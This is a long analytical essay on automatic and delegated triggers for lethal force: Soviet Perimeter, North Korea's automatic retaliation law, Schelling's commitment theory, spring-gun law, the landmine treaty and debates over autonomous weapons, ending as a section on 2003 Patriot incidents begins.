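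The officers would also have had little choice about the size of the attack. Kataev said that each command missile was linked to a particular group of missiles, so in principle the officers might have launched only some of the groups. But none of these accounts describes instructions for a limited response, and Korobushin spoke of launching everything that remained. The top leaders had more choice. Danilevich told Hines that Moscow publicly threatened a full response to a single American nuclear weapon, but that the leaders would actually have met to discuss what to do.

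An officer could have had a reason to refuse even if every reading was correct. Once the attack had happened, deterrence had failed, and launching would mainly have killed millions of people in another country. He could have refused on those grounds without any information from outside. But the more likely the officers are to refuse, the less Perimeter can calm the leaders above them, which was Yarynich's case for the system. In the earlier calculation, if the equipment works 90 percent of the time but the officers launch only half the time, the chance of retaliation falls to 45 percent. A leader should then stop waiting at about 65 percent certainty, instead of 91.

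The officers would have needed better information to catch a technical error. Perimeter's designers could have shown them the readings from individual sensors, so they could tell one explosion from a hundred, and given them a separate way to contact other surviving command posts. The designers could also have told the officers to wait. Soviet planners expected to lose most of their land-based missiles and still retaliate with the rest, so an hour's delay might have weakened the retaliation relatively little, and a surviving commander might have used that hour to contact the officers.

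## North Korea's automatic retaliation law and whether automatic threats work

The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, but North Korea put its threat of automatic retaliation into a published law. Only North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, can order the use of its nuclear weapons, so an enemy might hope to disable them by killing him. *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* (Davenport, 2022) reports that South Korea and the United States have simulated such a "decapitation" strike in joint exercises. North Korea's parliament, the Supreme People's Assembly, responded in September 2022 with a law under which an attack on the nuclear command would "automatically" trigger a nuclear strike. It is unclear whether North Korea has a machine that could do this, but it may not need one to deter enemies who believe the threat.

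### The clause of 2022

Article 3 of the law gives Kim "monolithic command" of the nuclear forces. A command organization whose members he appoints helps him decide to use nuclear weapons and carry out that decision. If the system for controlling these forces is "placed in danger" by an enemy attack, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately". The strike would follow an "operation plan decided in advance". Its targets would include the enemy's command center and the source of the attack, according to *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*, an APLN commentary by the South Korean defense researcher Lee Sangkyu.

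This threshold is much lower than Perimeter's, which required nuclear explosions and silence from the General Staff. The North Korean clause can apply even if Kim is alive and in contact with his forces, and even if the attack is conventional. A South Korean missile hitting a communications bunker early in a war could be enough to trigger it. Ankit Panda, a specialist on North Korea's nuclear forces, also reads the clause as an implicit warning against cyberattacks. In 19FortyFive's *North Korea Showcases to the World Its Dangerous Nuclear Weapons Strategy*, he writes that the United States and South Korea should not expect to escape retaliation by cutting Kim off from his weapons.

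Another part of the law reads more like a permission. It allows North Korea to use nuclear weapons first if it judges a "fatal military attack against important strategic objects" to be "on the horizon". Someone has to make that judgment and then choose to act on it. Under the retaliation clause, by contrast, a strike "shall be launched", and the clause doesn't specify who would launch it.

### What the 2026 constitution added

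South Korea released the text of a revised North Korean constitution in early May 2026. According to *Quick Take* (2026), from the North Korea-focused website 38 North, the text probably combines amendments from March 2026 with others made since 2021. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026) prints the old and new articles on command side by side. The 2023 article gave Kim command of all the armed forces without mentioning nuclear weapons. The new Article 89 gives him command of the nuclear forces specifically, and adds that he "may also delegate authority to use nuclear forces" to the state nuclear command organization.

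The institute calls this North Korea's first mention of delegation in connection with its nuclear command. In both the institute's translation of the article and 38 North's account, Kim "may" delegate, so he is free to keep the authority to himself. The institute's commentary paraphrases this as "should", which would make delegation a duty. The German broadcaster DW summarized the change as giving Kim exclusive authority over nuclear weapons, which fits the sentence about command but leaves out the one about delegation.

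Much of the press reported a different change. On May 9, The News International's *North Korea ‘will fire nuclear weapon’ if Kim is killed* (2026) reported that North Korea had changed its constitution to require a retaliatory nuclear strike if a foreign adversary assassinated Kim. Sinkewicz (2026), in *North Korea updates constitution to require automatic nuclear strike*, reported the same for Fox News, citing *The Telegraph*. The story was timely because an airstrike had killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on February 28. But the "revised Article 3" that The News International quoted is almost identical to the 2022 clause, which comes from the nuclear policy law, not the constitution.

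Bulin's headline, *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike*, merges the constitution with the older 2022 law, but the article separates them. Citing a report from the Korea JoongAng Daily, it says Article 89 of the constitution gives the head of the nuclear command a basis for deciding on retaliation, while the words "automatically and immediately" come from the 2022 law. 38 North's *North Korea’s Nuclear Doctrine* (2026), published two months after the headlines, also traces automatic use to that law.

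Even the sentence on delegation may be new only to the public. According to 38 North's May commentary, it very probably changed nothing in practice, because North Korea has most likely had plans for years to pass on launch authority. The Institute for the Study of War takes the change more seriously because North Korea is spreading its weapons among mobile units in remote areas. These units could lose contact with the capital in a war and would then be useless without their own authority to launch. The institute adds that nobody knows whether Kim would delegate it.

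Article 89 also leaves a gap because Kim has to delegate authority before an attack cuts him off, and a surprise strike could kill him first, as one killed Khamenei at the start of the war on Iran. To close the gap, Kim would have to delegate in peacetime, as Eisenhower did, and trust his officers with that authority every day.

### A machine, an order or a delegated decision

In the APLN commentary, Lee interprets "automatically" as "by machine." He considers it excessive to interpret the 2022 clause as delegation, and he expects North Korea to try to build something like Perimeter in the long term. He describes Perimeter as launching its command missile by itself, but the better evidence suggests that officers in a bunker would have made that decision, so a faithful copy would still include people.

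The clause's wording also makes it hard to build a machine that could carry it out. Sensors can detect a nuclear explosion or a dead telephone line, but not whether a command system is "in danger". Engineers would have to replace the phrase with something measurable, such as the loss of several communication links at once, which a power failure might also cause. Lee himself notes that North Korea's early warning is weak. Panda thought in 2022 that a technical system was unlikely for the time being, according to The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through in new N Korea nuclear*.

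On another reading, "automatically" describes an order that Kim has prepared in advance. When the law appeared, Smith and Bernstein had just compared the systems Kim might choose in *North Korean Nuclear Command and Control* (2022). They concluded in 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) that the law came closest to the simplest of these, a recorded or pre-programmed order sent to commanders when Kim feared an attack was about to remove him. People would pass the order on and carry it out, since the law gives the command organization a role through to execution. But they doubted that surviving leaders were meant to review the plan, and they found no sign that anyone would inherit Kim's authority.

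Panda suggested that the decision might instead be delegated to a senior official, such as the ruling party's first secretary, who could authorize the release of the weapons by confirming that Kim was dead. Article 89 makes this reading more plausible than it was in 2022. Delegation also carries the political risks that Smith and Bernstein describe. A named successor could become a rival while Kim is alive. Kim has also replaced his senior commanders far more often than his father and grandfather did, which suggests he does not trust them much.

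Read together, the two texts best fit a standing order. Kim may give the nuclear command the authority to launch, and the law then requires that a strike "shall" follow. Once the command's members agreed that the system was in danger, they would have no right to withhold the strike. But they would first have to decide whether it was in danger, and that wording is loose enough to give them room to wait. American commanders have similar discretion when they judge "hostile intent". No published text shows whether a secret operation plan removes the North Korean command's discretion.

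### Schelling's case for giving up the choice

Bargaining theory helps explain Kim's interest in the word "automatically". A country that carried out a nuclear threat against a nuclear-armed opponent would probably be destroyed in return, so the opponent may expect it to back down. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that the threatener can escape this problem by losing the ability to back down. He wrote in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

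His main example is a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. Simply refusing to go higher is unconvincing, because the seller knows the house is worth $20,000 to him. The buyer therefore makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, so he would rather walk away. The seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer saves up to $4,000 just by making some of his own options worse.

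Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, apply the argument to nuclear launch. Leaders have other ways to make a threat believable, such as promising in public to carry it out, raising the alert level or giving launch authority to junior officers. With each of these, a person can still reconsider at the last moment. A computer would launch even if doing so were irrational or disastrous, unless someone had programmed it to take that into account. If the opponent understands this and gives way, the leader wins without a launch or a war. Schwartz and Horowitz consider such systems very dangerous and do not recommend them, but they think a leader could be tempted to use one.

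The argument fits a decapitation strike particularly well. Once Kim is dead, retaliation cannot save him and would probably kill the subordinates who order it. Smith and Bernstein point out that a successor might hold back to survive. If American planners expect this, killing Kim looks much less dangerous to them, however determined he is while alive. So Kim, unlike Schelling's buyer, needs to constrain the people who would outlive him more than himself, and an automatic strike would do that.

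### The game of chicken and the false alarm

The game of chicken illustrates Schelling's argument. Two drivers head straight for each other, and whoever swerves loses. Each cell of the table shows how good the outcome is for driver A and then for driver B. The numbers are illustrative.

| | B swerves | B drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A drives on** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

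Each driver wants to drive on if the other swerves, and to swerve if the other drives on, but neither knows what the other will do. Suppose A throws the steering wheel out of the window where B can see it. B can swerve and get −1 or drive on and get −10, so B swerves and A gets 1, the best result in the table.

This works only if A is the first to give up control. If B has already thrown out a steering wheel and A does the same without having seen it, they crash. Schelling describes the same danger in a negotiation by mail, where each side posts a binding final offer before the other's arrives. South Korea's "Kill Chain" plan calls for preemptive strikes on the North's missiles, and possibly its leaders, if an attack appears imminent. North Korea's law allows a nuclear strike if an attack on important targets appears imminent. The two Koreas therefore face a version of Schelling's danger,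 because each side's preparations could look to the other like an imminent attack. Both plans still require someone to decide to strike, so there is a chance to stop that would not exist if both responses were automatic.

A machine can also misread what the other driver does. Suppose that with probability *e* it drives A's car into B even though B has swerved. A's expected result is (1 − *e*) × 1 + *e* × (−10), or 1 − 11*e*. If A could have kept the wheel and settled for a draw, worth 0, commitment is the better choice only while *e* is below 1/11, or about 9 percent. In general, if winning is worth *G* and a crash is worth −*C*, the limit is *G*/(*G* + *C*). A nuclear war is far more than ten times as bad as losing most disputes, and with a crash at −1,000, the limit falls to about 0.1 percent.

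The limit applies to the total risk over the whole time the system is switched on. A system with a 1 percent chance of a false launch each year has a 9.6 percent chance of at least one over ten years. Even with the milder payoffs, that is too much to risk for a single win. Leaders could reduce the danger by switching the system on only in a crisis, as the Soviet designers proposed for the automatic version of Perimeter. But false alarms are more likely in a crisis, because forces are moving, radars are busy and communications fail.

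The worse a crash would be, the less certain B also needs to be that A will drive on. If B thinks A will drive on with probability *r*, swerving is worth −*r* to B on average, and driving on is worth 1 − 11*r*. B should swerve once *r* is above 10 percent. If a crash is worth −1,000 to B, that threshold falls to 0.1 percent. So a threat of nuclear war can work even if the other side thinks it will probably not be carried out, and a leader who keeps the final choice may be frightening enough. Schelling (1980) discusses such threats in "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance", a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*. Schwartz and Horowitz retell his example of two climbers tied together. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but one can frighten the other by moving closer to the edge.

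The case for an automatic trigger is therefore strongest when a person would almost certainly not carry out the threat. This may be true of Kim's surviving subordinates, but it is less likely to be true of a living leader under attack, who may act out of pride, anger or concern for his reputation, and whose enemies cannot be sure how he will react.

Kim's calculation differs from the one in the chicken game because a mistaken launch would probably bring an American response that killed him, which is about as bad for him as the decapitation strike he fears. An automatic system therefore helps him only if it reduces the chance of an attack by more than the chance of a false launch. If it cut the yearly chance of an attack from 3 percent to 1 percent, he could accept a yearly chance of a false launch of up to 2 percent. The people of Seoul would not accept that risk, because a false launch could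 kill them and Kim's safety is worth little to them. An authorizer who considers only his own survival will therefore choose an automatic trigger too readily.

### Testing automatic threats on the British

No government is known to have used an automatic nuclear threat in a real dispute, so Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea with surveys. Respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030, in a scenario that had three versions. In the first, President Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there, but does not mention nuclear weapons. In the second and third, he threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO ignores the warning. The second version leaves the launch to people, while in the third, artificial intelligence launches the weapon when Russia's early-warning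 systems detect NATO's missiles or aircraft.

The first study, in September 2023, surveyed 800 members of the British public. All of them read the vague warning, then about half read one explicit threat and the rest read the other. Automation raised the perceived chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied it by 12.3 percentage points. It also made people more willing to give way: 20 percent strongly opposed defying Putin when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9 percent when he kept control. The perceived chance of a mistaken nuclear launch, even if NATO obeyed, rose by more than 13 percentage points.

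The wording of that study may have exaggerated the difference. One group read that Putin would make the final decision, and the other read that a computer would make it "rather than Putin". Schwartz and Horowitz removed both sentences for their second study, of about 1,060 people, in February 2024. Respondents still thought the automatic threat was more likely to be carried out, but the difference in willingness to defy the threat was no longer statistically significant.

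In October 2024 the same shorter wording went to 117 members of Parliament, who each read all three versions.

| Average answer from MPs | Vague warning | Explicit threat, launched by people | Explicit threat, launched automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO defies Russia | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to defying Russia (7-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of accidental nuclear use | – | 26.3% | 28.2% |

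The MPs saw no real difference between the two explicit threats in the chance of nuclear use or of an accident. Yet support for defying Putin was about 9 percentage points lower when the launch was automatic, a difference of about ten people in a group of 117. This fits poorly with the commitment argument, in which people give way because they have become more certain that the threat is real. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for a new technology, and more afraid of the worst case because nobody can bargain with a computer. The MPs may also have thought that backing down from a machine would be easier to explain to voters. The study did not test either explanation.

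The MPs' estimates are also surprisingly low for a system that is supposed to leave nobody a choice. They had read that the machine was on and would launch if NATO crossed the line, but on average they put the chance of nuclear use at 39 percent. They did not think automation came close to committing Putin to a launch. They may have expected the machine to fail or Putin to switch it off, or they may not have believed the story.

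The explicit threat each member of the public read was chosen at random, so these surveys are good evidence that automation itself changed people's answers. They are much weaker evidence of what a government would do, because respondents had a few minutes, no classified intelligence and nothing at stake, while a real cabinet would argue for days with its allies and military advisers. The MPs read both explicit threats, so some may have answered differently simply because the contrast suggested they should. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research that found such effects to be small.

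The results may also not carry over to North Korea. Putin's hypothetical threat is meant to protect a conquest, and many people would doubt that anyone would start a nuclear war for Estonia. A threat to retaliate for the killing of a head of state is easier to believe even if it isn't automatic, so making it automatic may add less credibility.

### Making an automatic threat believed

Every explicit threat in the surveys came with a statement that British and American intelligence had confirmed it. For the automatic version, this included confirmation that the system was on, which a real opponent would seldom know. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that doubt about whether a system is on could weaken the threat, and they left that question to later research.

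Schelling calls a commitment that the other side cannot see and understand a "needless surrender of flexibility". A secret trigger carries the full risk of a false launch but deters nobody. North Korea avoided that mistake by publishing its clause, but publication does not prove that a working system exists. The clause also does not bind Kim, since the assembly that passed it is largely symbolic. Davenport doubts that the law would restrain the government if circumstances changed. In one of Schelling's examples, American negotiators can hold firm because Congress has fixed their position by law and will not meet again in time to change it, but Kim has no legislature that could constrain him in this way.

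A government can also claim to have an automatic system while secretly leaving the decision to its officers, which gives it some deterrence without the risk that a faulty sensor starts a war. Its enemies can work this out, so they have reason to doubt any such claim. The government could remove the doubt by showing them how the sensors and communications work, but that would also reveal what to jam, hack or bomb.

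A doubtful threat can still work, as the chicken game shows, but publishing one has drawbacks. In the first British study, compared with the vague warning, both explicit nuclear threats made people see Russia as more dangerous and increased the share who wanted significantly higher defense spending. The United States and South Korea reacted similarly to North Korea's law. Within days, they called it "escalatory and destabilizing", and Washington promised to keep sending strategic forces to the region.

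Nobody has attacked Kim since the clause was adopted in 2022, but nobody had attacked him before then either, so the absence of an attack doesn't show whether the clause has protected him. In early 2026 American forces seized the president of Venezuela, and an Israeli strike with American support killed Iran's supreme leader, Khamenei. Neither country had nuclear weapons, while North Korea had an estimated 60 to 100 by July 2026, according to 38 North. An arsenal of that size would make an attack on Kim extremely dangerous even without the word "automatically" in the law.

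## Spring guns and landmines: the law on devices that fire with nobody present

North Korea has never had to apply its clause on automatic retaliation, but people have long set much smaller automatic triggers on their own property, and courts have had to decide the legal consequences when one goes off. A spring gun, or trap gun, is a loaded firearm that fires when an intruder disturbs a wire or string connected to it. The owner sets the condition for firing in advance and is usually absent when the gun fires. Many landmines work the same way, and most governments have agreed by treaty not to use the kind that a person on foot sets off.

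### The pistol in the garage

Don Ceballos lived alone above a garage in San Anselmo, California. According to the Supreme Court of California's *People v. Ceballos* (1974), someone stole tools from his home in March 1970, and on May 12 he found the lock on the garage doors bent and pry marks on one of them. The next day he mounted a loaded .22 caliber pistol inside, aimed at the middle of the doors and wired to fire if anyone opened one of them several inches. Two days later, while he was out, two unarmed boys aged 16 and 15 came to the house. The older boy, Stephen, removed the lock with a crowbar and pulled the door, and the pistol shot him in the face. He testified that he had wanted musical equipment to sell because he owed a friend money, but had not definitely decided to steal anything.

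A jury convicted Ceballos of assault with a deadly weapon, and he received probation. On appeal he argued that he could lawfully have shot Stephen if he had been at home, because Stephen was attempting a burglary, and that he could therefore set a pistol to fire in his absence. Courts in several other states had accepted this reasoning and held that the owner of a spring gun was not liable if the intrusion would in fact have justified shooting the intruder in person.

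All seven judges refused to adopt the rule in criminal cases. They reasoned that a person who is present may realize that deadly force is unnecessary, while deadly devices are "without mercy or discretion". The next person through the door could be a child, or a firefighter or police officer on duty.

They also objected that under such a rule "liability depends upon fortuitous results", a phrase from the commentary to a model criminal code. Suppose two neighbors wire identical pistols to identical doors. A murderous intruder opens one door and a firefighter opens the other. The rule would clear the neighbor whose gun shot the intruder and convict the other, although both did the same thing and neither knew who would come. Neither could have used the rule to decide beforehand whether to set the gun.

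Ceballos would have lost even under the rule he wanted. The court held that a burglary justifies deadly force only if it threatens death or serious injury, or reasonably seems to, and there was nobody in the building for the boys to hurt. That leaves little room for spring guns in empty buildings, because owners use them to guard property while they are away, when the main justification for killing is missing.

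Even the states that accepted the rule were stricter about mistakes when a device fired than when a person did. A homeowner who is present can be excused for reasonably misjudging how dangerous an intruder is. Under the version of the rule that the court quoted from a standard summary of American civil law, the owner of a device is excused only if the intruder really was dangerous. The court explained that the owner, if present, would ordinarily have had a chance to see the real situation.

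### Posner's case against a flat rule

In 1820 an English court held that a trespasser who knew there were spring guns in a wood could not sue after setting one off by stepping on a wire. The decision caused such protest that in 1827 Parliament made it a crime to set spring guns with intent to cause serious injury, except to protect a house between sunset and sunrise, when the family was likely to be inside.

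The California judges cited Posner (1971), who opposed the "do by device" rule for different reasons. In *Killing or Wounding to Protect a Property Interest*, he looked, as an economist would, for the rule that keeps the total cost of theft, protection and injury lowest. He concluded that neither a blanket permission nor a blanket ban was likely to do this. He thought courts should instead ask whether setting the gun was reasonable, given the value of the property, the cost of protecting it in other ways, the chance of innocent people wandering in, the warning given and how deadly the device was. Where the police are far away and a watchman would cost more than the goods are worth, a ban may leave the owner with no affordable protection.

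Posner's test avoids the objection about fortuitous results because it applies to the decision to set the gun, not to who happens to open the door. Most spring guns would still fail it. Ceballos had about $2,500 worth of property in his garage. Suppose, for illustration, that a life is worth $1 million in the money of the time, that a theft was otherwise certain, and that the thief's life counts for nothing. The gun was then worth setting only if the chance of its killing an innocent person was below one in 400. If the thief's life counts too, the gun was not worth setting.

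The best-known American spring-gun case, *Katko v. Briney*, shows how the test might work. Open Casebook's *Marvin Katko, Appellee, v. Edward Briney and Bertha L. Briney, Appellants* describes how the Brineys boarded up an empty house in Iowa after a series of trespasses. They put up "no trespass" signs and wired a gun to a bedroom door, but posted no warning about the gun. The gun wounded Katko, who had earlier taken old bottles and fruit jars from the house. He sued, and a jury awarded him $30,000. Nearly all of Posner's considerations weigh against the Brineys, since they used a deadly weapon without warning to protect things of little value.

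Posner and the California court disagree mainly about who should estimate the value of a person's presence. Posner values presence to the extent that it prevents bad shots, and he would let a court weigh that benefit against the burden of having someone there in each case. The court thought the danger was general enough to rule out the excuse in advance.

### Who sets off the mine

Governments chose a flat ban for one kind of military trigger. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the Ottawa Treaty, under which members promise "never under any circumstances" to use, produce, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), members must also destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten. The ban covers mines designed to explode from the presence, proximity or contact of a person, which Abramson (2026), in *Countries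 Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls "victim-activated". The explosive itself makes no difference:

| Device | What sets it off | Ottawa Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Buried pressure mine | A person stepping on it | Banned |
| Fragmentation mine with a tripwire | A person catching the wire | Banned |
| Fragmentation mine with only a hand switch | A soldier who is watching | Not banned |
| Antitank mine | A vehicle | Not banned |

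A soldier who controls a mine with a switch can see that the person on the path is a child and choose not to press it. This is control by consent. The switch also means that the mine stops endangering passers-by once the soldier leaves, unless someone tampers with it. A pressure mine poses a problem that spring guns rarely do, because it keeps working after the war has ended and everyone who knew where it was has died.

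Antitank mines limit mistakes in a different way, by using a weight threshold that a person on foot is normally too light to meet. This protects most innocent people, but a bus or a tractor is heavy enough to set off a mine, so the threshold doesn't protect bus passengers or a farmer plowing a field.

A weaker agreement from 1996, the amended mines protocol to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, lets soldiers leave certain mines that fire in one direction unfenced for up to 72 hours, even with a tripwire, if they stay close by and keep civilians out. The soldiers are then present but do not control the shot, because a sentry can shout at a farmer who is walking toward the tripwire but cannot stop the mine from firing once the farmer has caught the wire.

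### Five countries leave the treaty

On March 18, 2025, the defense ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the Ottawa Treaty. They wrote in the *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence* (Polish Ministry of National Defence, 2025) that the region's security had "fundamentally deteriorated" and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" to use new weapons. Finland's prime minister made a similar announcement in April. Abramson reports that all five countries gave six months' formal notice between June 27 and August 20. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect in December, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's on February 20. The treaty still has 162 members.

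The freedom the ministers wanted belongs to whoever authorizes the mines. A government outside the treaty can decide whether, where and when to lay them, but once they are laid, nobody decides whether a particular person who steps on one should die.

Russia never joined the treaty. Ukraine's foreign ministry, quoted in Global Rift, says that Russia's mass use of mines has created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?*, a study by the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI), found that the most important cause of Finland's change of mind was a new assessment of Russian strategy and tactics, based on the war in Ukraine. Other causes included political shifts in Finland and the United States, and Finland's demography and economy. Mines are useful to a country with few people and a long border because they work without a soldier beside them.

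Ukraine is still a member but says it has suspended the treaty during the war. The other members rejected this at their meeting in December 2025. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and a country in an armed conflict cannot withdraw. UN News (2025) describes signs of new Ukrainian mine use in 2024 and 2025, including mines apparently dropped by drones. Russia and Myanmar, which are not members, have used anti-personnel mines extensively, according to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025).

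The five countries that left have so far announced purchases and preparations more than actual minefields:

- Finland plans to buy a million mines for about €100 million by 2028, according to The Moscow Times' *Финляндия закупит миллион противопехотных мин* (2026), which cites the Finnish broadcaster Yle. That is about €100 per mine. ReliefWeb notes that Finland finished destroying its previous million in 2015. The new ones are to stay in storage in peacetime, according to Говорит Москва's *Финляндия планирует нарастить арсенал противопехотных мин*.
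- Poland wants to be able to mine its borders within 48 hours of a threat, Prime Minister Donald Tusk said, according to Counter-IED Report's *Finland and Lithuania set to produce anti-personnel mines*. ta3's *Na hranici s Ruskom rastie obranný val NATO* (2026) describes trenches, concrete obstacles and minefields in preparation on its border with the Russian region of Kaliningrad. Polish engineers have designed mines that leap up before exploding and others that go off when someone pulls a cord, according to Spider's Web's *Tym Polska chce zatrzymać wrogich żołnierzy* (2026). The cord is essentially Ceballos's wire.
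- Lithuania decided in May 2025 to lay antitank mines along its borders with Belarus and Russia, as Gosselin-Malo (2025), in *Lithuania to lay antitank mines along its borders with Belarus, Russia*, reports. The treaty never prevented this.

If a country keeps its mines in a warehouse, someone still has to decide to lay them when a crisis comes, just as someone would have had to decide to switch on the automatic version of Perimeter. But simple mines can't be switched off once they are buried, so if the crisis passes, someone has to find each one and dig it up.

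Newer designs could change that. Finland's first mines will be simple and cheap, with remote control and automatic neutralization left for later, according to Militarnyi's *Finland to Begin Purchasing and Manufacturing Anti-Personnel Mines in 2026*. In the United States, which never joined the treaty, a December 2025 memo by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth lets senior commanders decide where and when to use "non-persistent" mines, which stop working after a time. A timer limits how long a mine is dangerous, but it does nothing to prevent the mine from harming a civilian instead of a soldier while it is live.

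Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes this partly to new use, production and acquisition of mines. At least 84 percent of the casualties were civilians. The count includes casualties from unexploded shells and bombs, and armies at war seldom publish their own losses to mines, so the civilian share for mines alone could be lower.

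A mine on a country's own soil is also less likely than most triggers to escalate a conflict, because it harms only people who come to it. This helps explain why a government that would never automate its missiles might accept an automatic weapon at the border. In peacetime, though, the people most likely to walk there are its own citizens. Fences and signs would help people avoid the danger, as the trespasser in the English wood could have done, but they would be less help to a small child or someone running from something. According to ReliefWeb, the five countries have hardly discussed in public where their mines might go, or how to mark and fence them.

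### Permission to kill and freedom to spare

Only part of the reasoning in *Ceballos* applies to war. A homeowner needs a justification for each shooting, but as the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller points out in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), a soldier fighting enemy soldiers mostly does not. The law of war allows a soldier to kill an enemy combatant at any time and place unless that person is out of the fight, for example because of surrender, capture or serious wounds.

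But the law of war does not generally require a soldier to kill, either. A soldier's orders may require it, but the law itself grants something close to a standing permission. An autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further human action, could be programmed to fire whenever the law allows. It would then kill everyone whom a soldier could lawfully have killed but might have spared. The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus, whom Heller quotes, wants to keep a human at the point of attack to protect "the freedom not to pull the trigger".

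Michael Walzer's history of moral problems in war includes a case from Anzio, Italy, in World War II. British soldiers saw a German who was enjoying a fine spring day and had not noticed that he was exposed to their fire. They discussed whether to kill him and decided to scare him away, whereas a machine programmed to attack enemy soldiers would have attacked him.

Peter Asaro, a philosopher and co-founder of a group that campaigns for limits on military robots, wants a human to decide whether to use lethal force even when this would spare nobody. He argues that an officer can pass authority to use force only to another responsible person, and must then supervise that person. In his view, an autonomous weapon can never hold a permission to use force because a machine cannot bear responsibility. Asaro proposes a treaty requiring an informed and considered human decision before each use of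 lethal force. Approving a stream of targets without enough time or information would not meet this standard. If a computer became better than soldiers at telling civilians from combatants, Asaro would have it advise the soldiers, who would still make the decision.

### Heller's reply

Heller answers that critics compare machines with an idealized soldier who sees clearly, reasons well and controls their anger. Real soldiers are tired, frightened and sometimes vengeful, and some murder civilians. Machines feel no fear or anger. They also lack compassion, but Heller thinks this loss is small.

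Much of modern war gives soldiers little occasion for compassion. A bomber crew at 25,000 feet cannot see the faces of the people below. Compassion also cannot prevent accidents, and Heller cites estimates that misidentification caused 70 percent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, or 50 percent in Afghanistan alone. He reads figures from Vietnam as showing that about 90 percent of soldiers will kill an enemy they face and are permitted to kill. Sparing an enemy can also lead to more deaths later. The British sergeant at Anzio complained that the German would now tell his friends where the British trenches were.

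The Vietnam figure is weak evidence about mercy. According to Heller's footnote, it is the share of soldiers who shoot at the enemy during combat, and a soldier who fires in most battles may still let one man go, as those at Anzio did. The misidentification figures cover only people who died, so they leave out civilians whom a soldier recognized in time. They show that human recognition often fails, but not how often it succeeds, which one would need to know before replacing it.

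Even so, the figures support part of Heller's argument. If half or more of civilian deaths come from mistaken identity, a machine that made far fewer such mistakes could save many more civilians than battlefield mercy does. Heller admits that machines will sometimes have difficulty telling civilians from combatants, so this advantage depends on how well a particular weapon performs.

Heller also denies that a machine decides anything. When an autonomous weapon kills, he writes, "a human has decided to kill", and that human is whoever chose what it would attack. He wants people to check carefully, before a weapon is used, that it can carry out a lawful mission, an approach that the engineer M. L. Cummings calls "meaningful human certification". The people doing these checks have time and quiet that soldiers in combat lack.

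Ceballos also had time and quiet. He set his pistol the day after finding the pry marks, with no burglar in front of him, and it still shot a 16-year-old boy. Calm did not help him, because he could not know on May 13 who would open the door on May 15. A modern weapon with cameras would detect far more about its target than a wire can, so the comparison understates what Heller's machines could do. But the case shows that a person who sets the conditions calmly still lacks any information that arrives later. Either the device must be able to use that information or somebody must still be able to step in.

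### What only a person can supply

The California judges put mercy and discretion in the same phrase. But at least three different things can be lost when a device fires by itself, and some of them need a person present more than others do.

Recognizing the unexpected requires information and the ability to interpret it. Ceballos's wire could detect only that a door had moved. A camera with good software could tell a boy from a man, and so can a soldier who watches by video link and controls the weapon remotely. Someone or something therefore has to look, but no person has to be on the spot. But software may fail in a situation its designers never tested, and every copy of the weapon may then make the same mistake, whereas sentries probably won't all misread the situation in the same way.

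Correcting an error requires a way to stop the weapon. A soldier who shoots a farmer by mistake can cease fire and warn the others, but after a mine kills a farmer, the mine next to it is still live. A timer or a remote switch can do much of what a person would do, and may do it more reliably than a frightened soldier. The switch helps only if someone finds out about the mistake, and the timer only if it runs out before the next victim arrives.

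Mercy is different because there may be no error to find. The German at Anzio was an enemy soldier, the British had identified him correctly and the law allowed them to shoot. A programmer could save some of the same people by writing a rule to spare soldiers who are off guard. But the authorizer would then be showing leniency to a whole class of people, decided beforehand. Unless a machine can be designed to hold fire for reasons outside its firing rule, only a human deciding at the moment of firing can spare one person whom the rules would let it kill. Heller gives good reasons to think such mercy is too rare to outweigh a large difference in civilian deaths.

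His argument is weaker for escalatory actions, because a single refusal in a crisis between nuclear powers may prevent a war, while a rare refusal changes little on a battlefield where thousands of soldiers fire every day. Kennedy put off the reprisal over Cuba out of prudence, but he relied on the same thing mercy requires, the freedom to hold back when the time comes to act.

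## Patriot missile batteries in Iraq, 2003

Unlike buried mines, the Patriot air-defense missiles used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq were operated by American soldiers who sat at consoles and could hold fire. Even so, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in the first two weeks of the war, killing three people. In the first case, the crew chose to launch. In the second, an officer ordered a battery to ready its launchers, and the battery's computer then fired automatically.

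### How a battery classifies a track

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and about eight launchers, and several batteries report to a battalion command center. The radar follows each object it detects as a "track". According to the US Army manual chapter *Patriot Air Defense System*, the battery classifies each track as unknown, friendly or hostile, and can then send a launch command against a hostile one.

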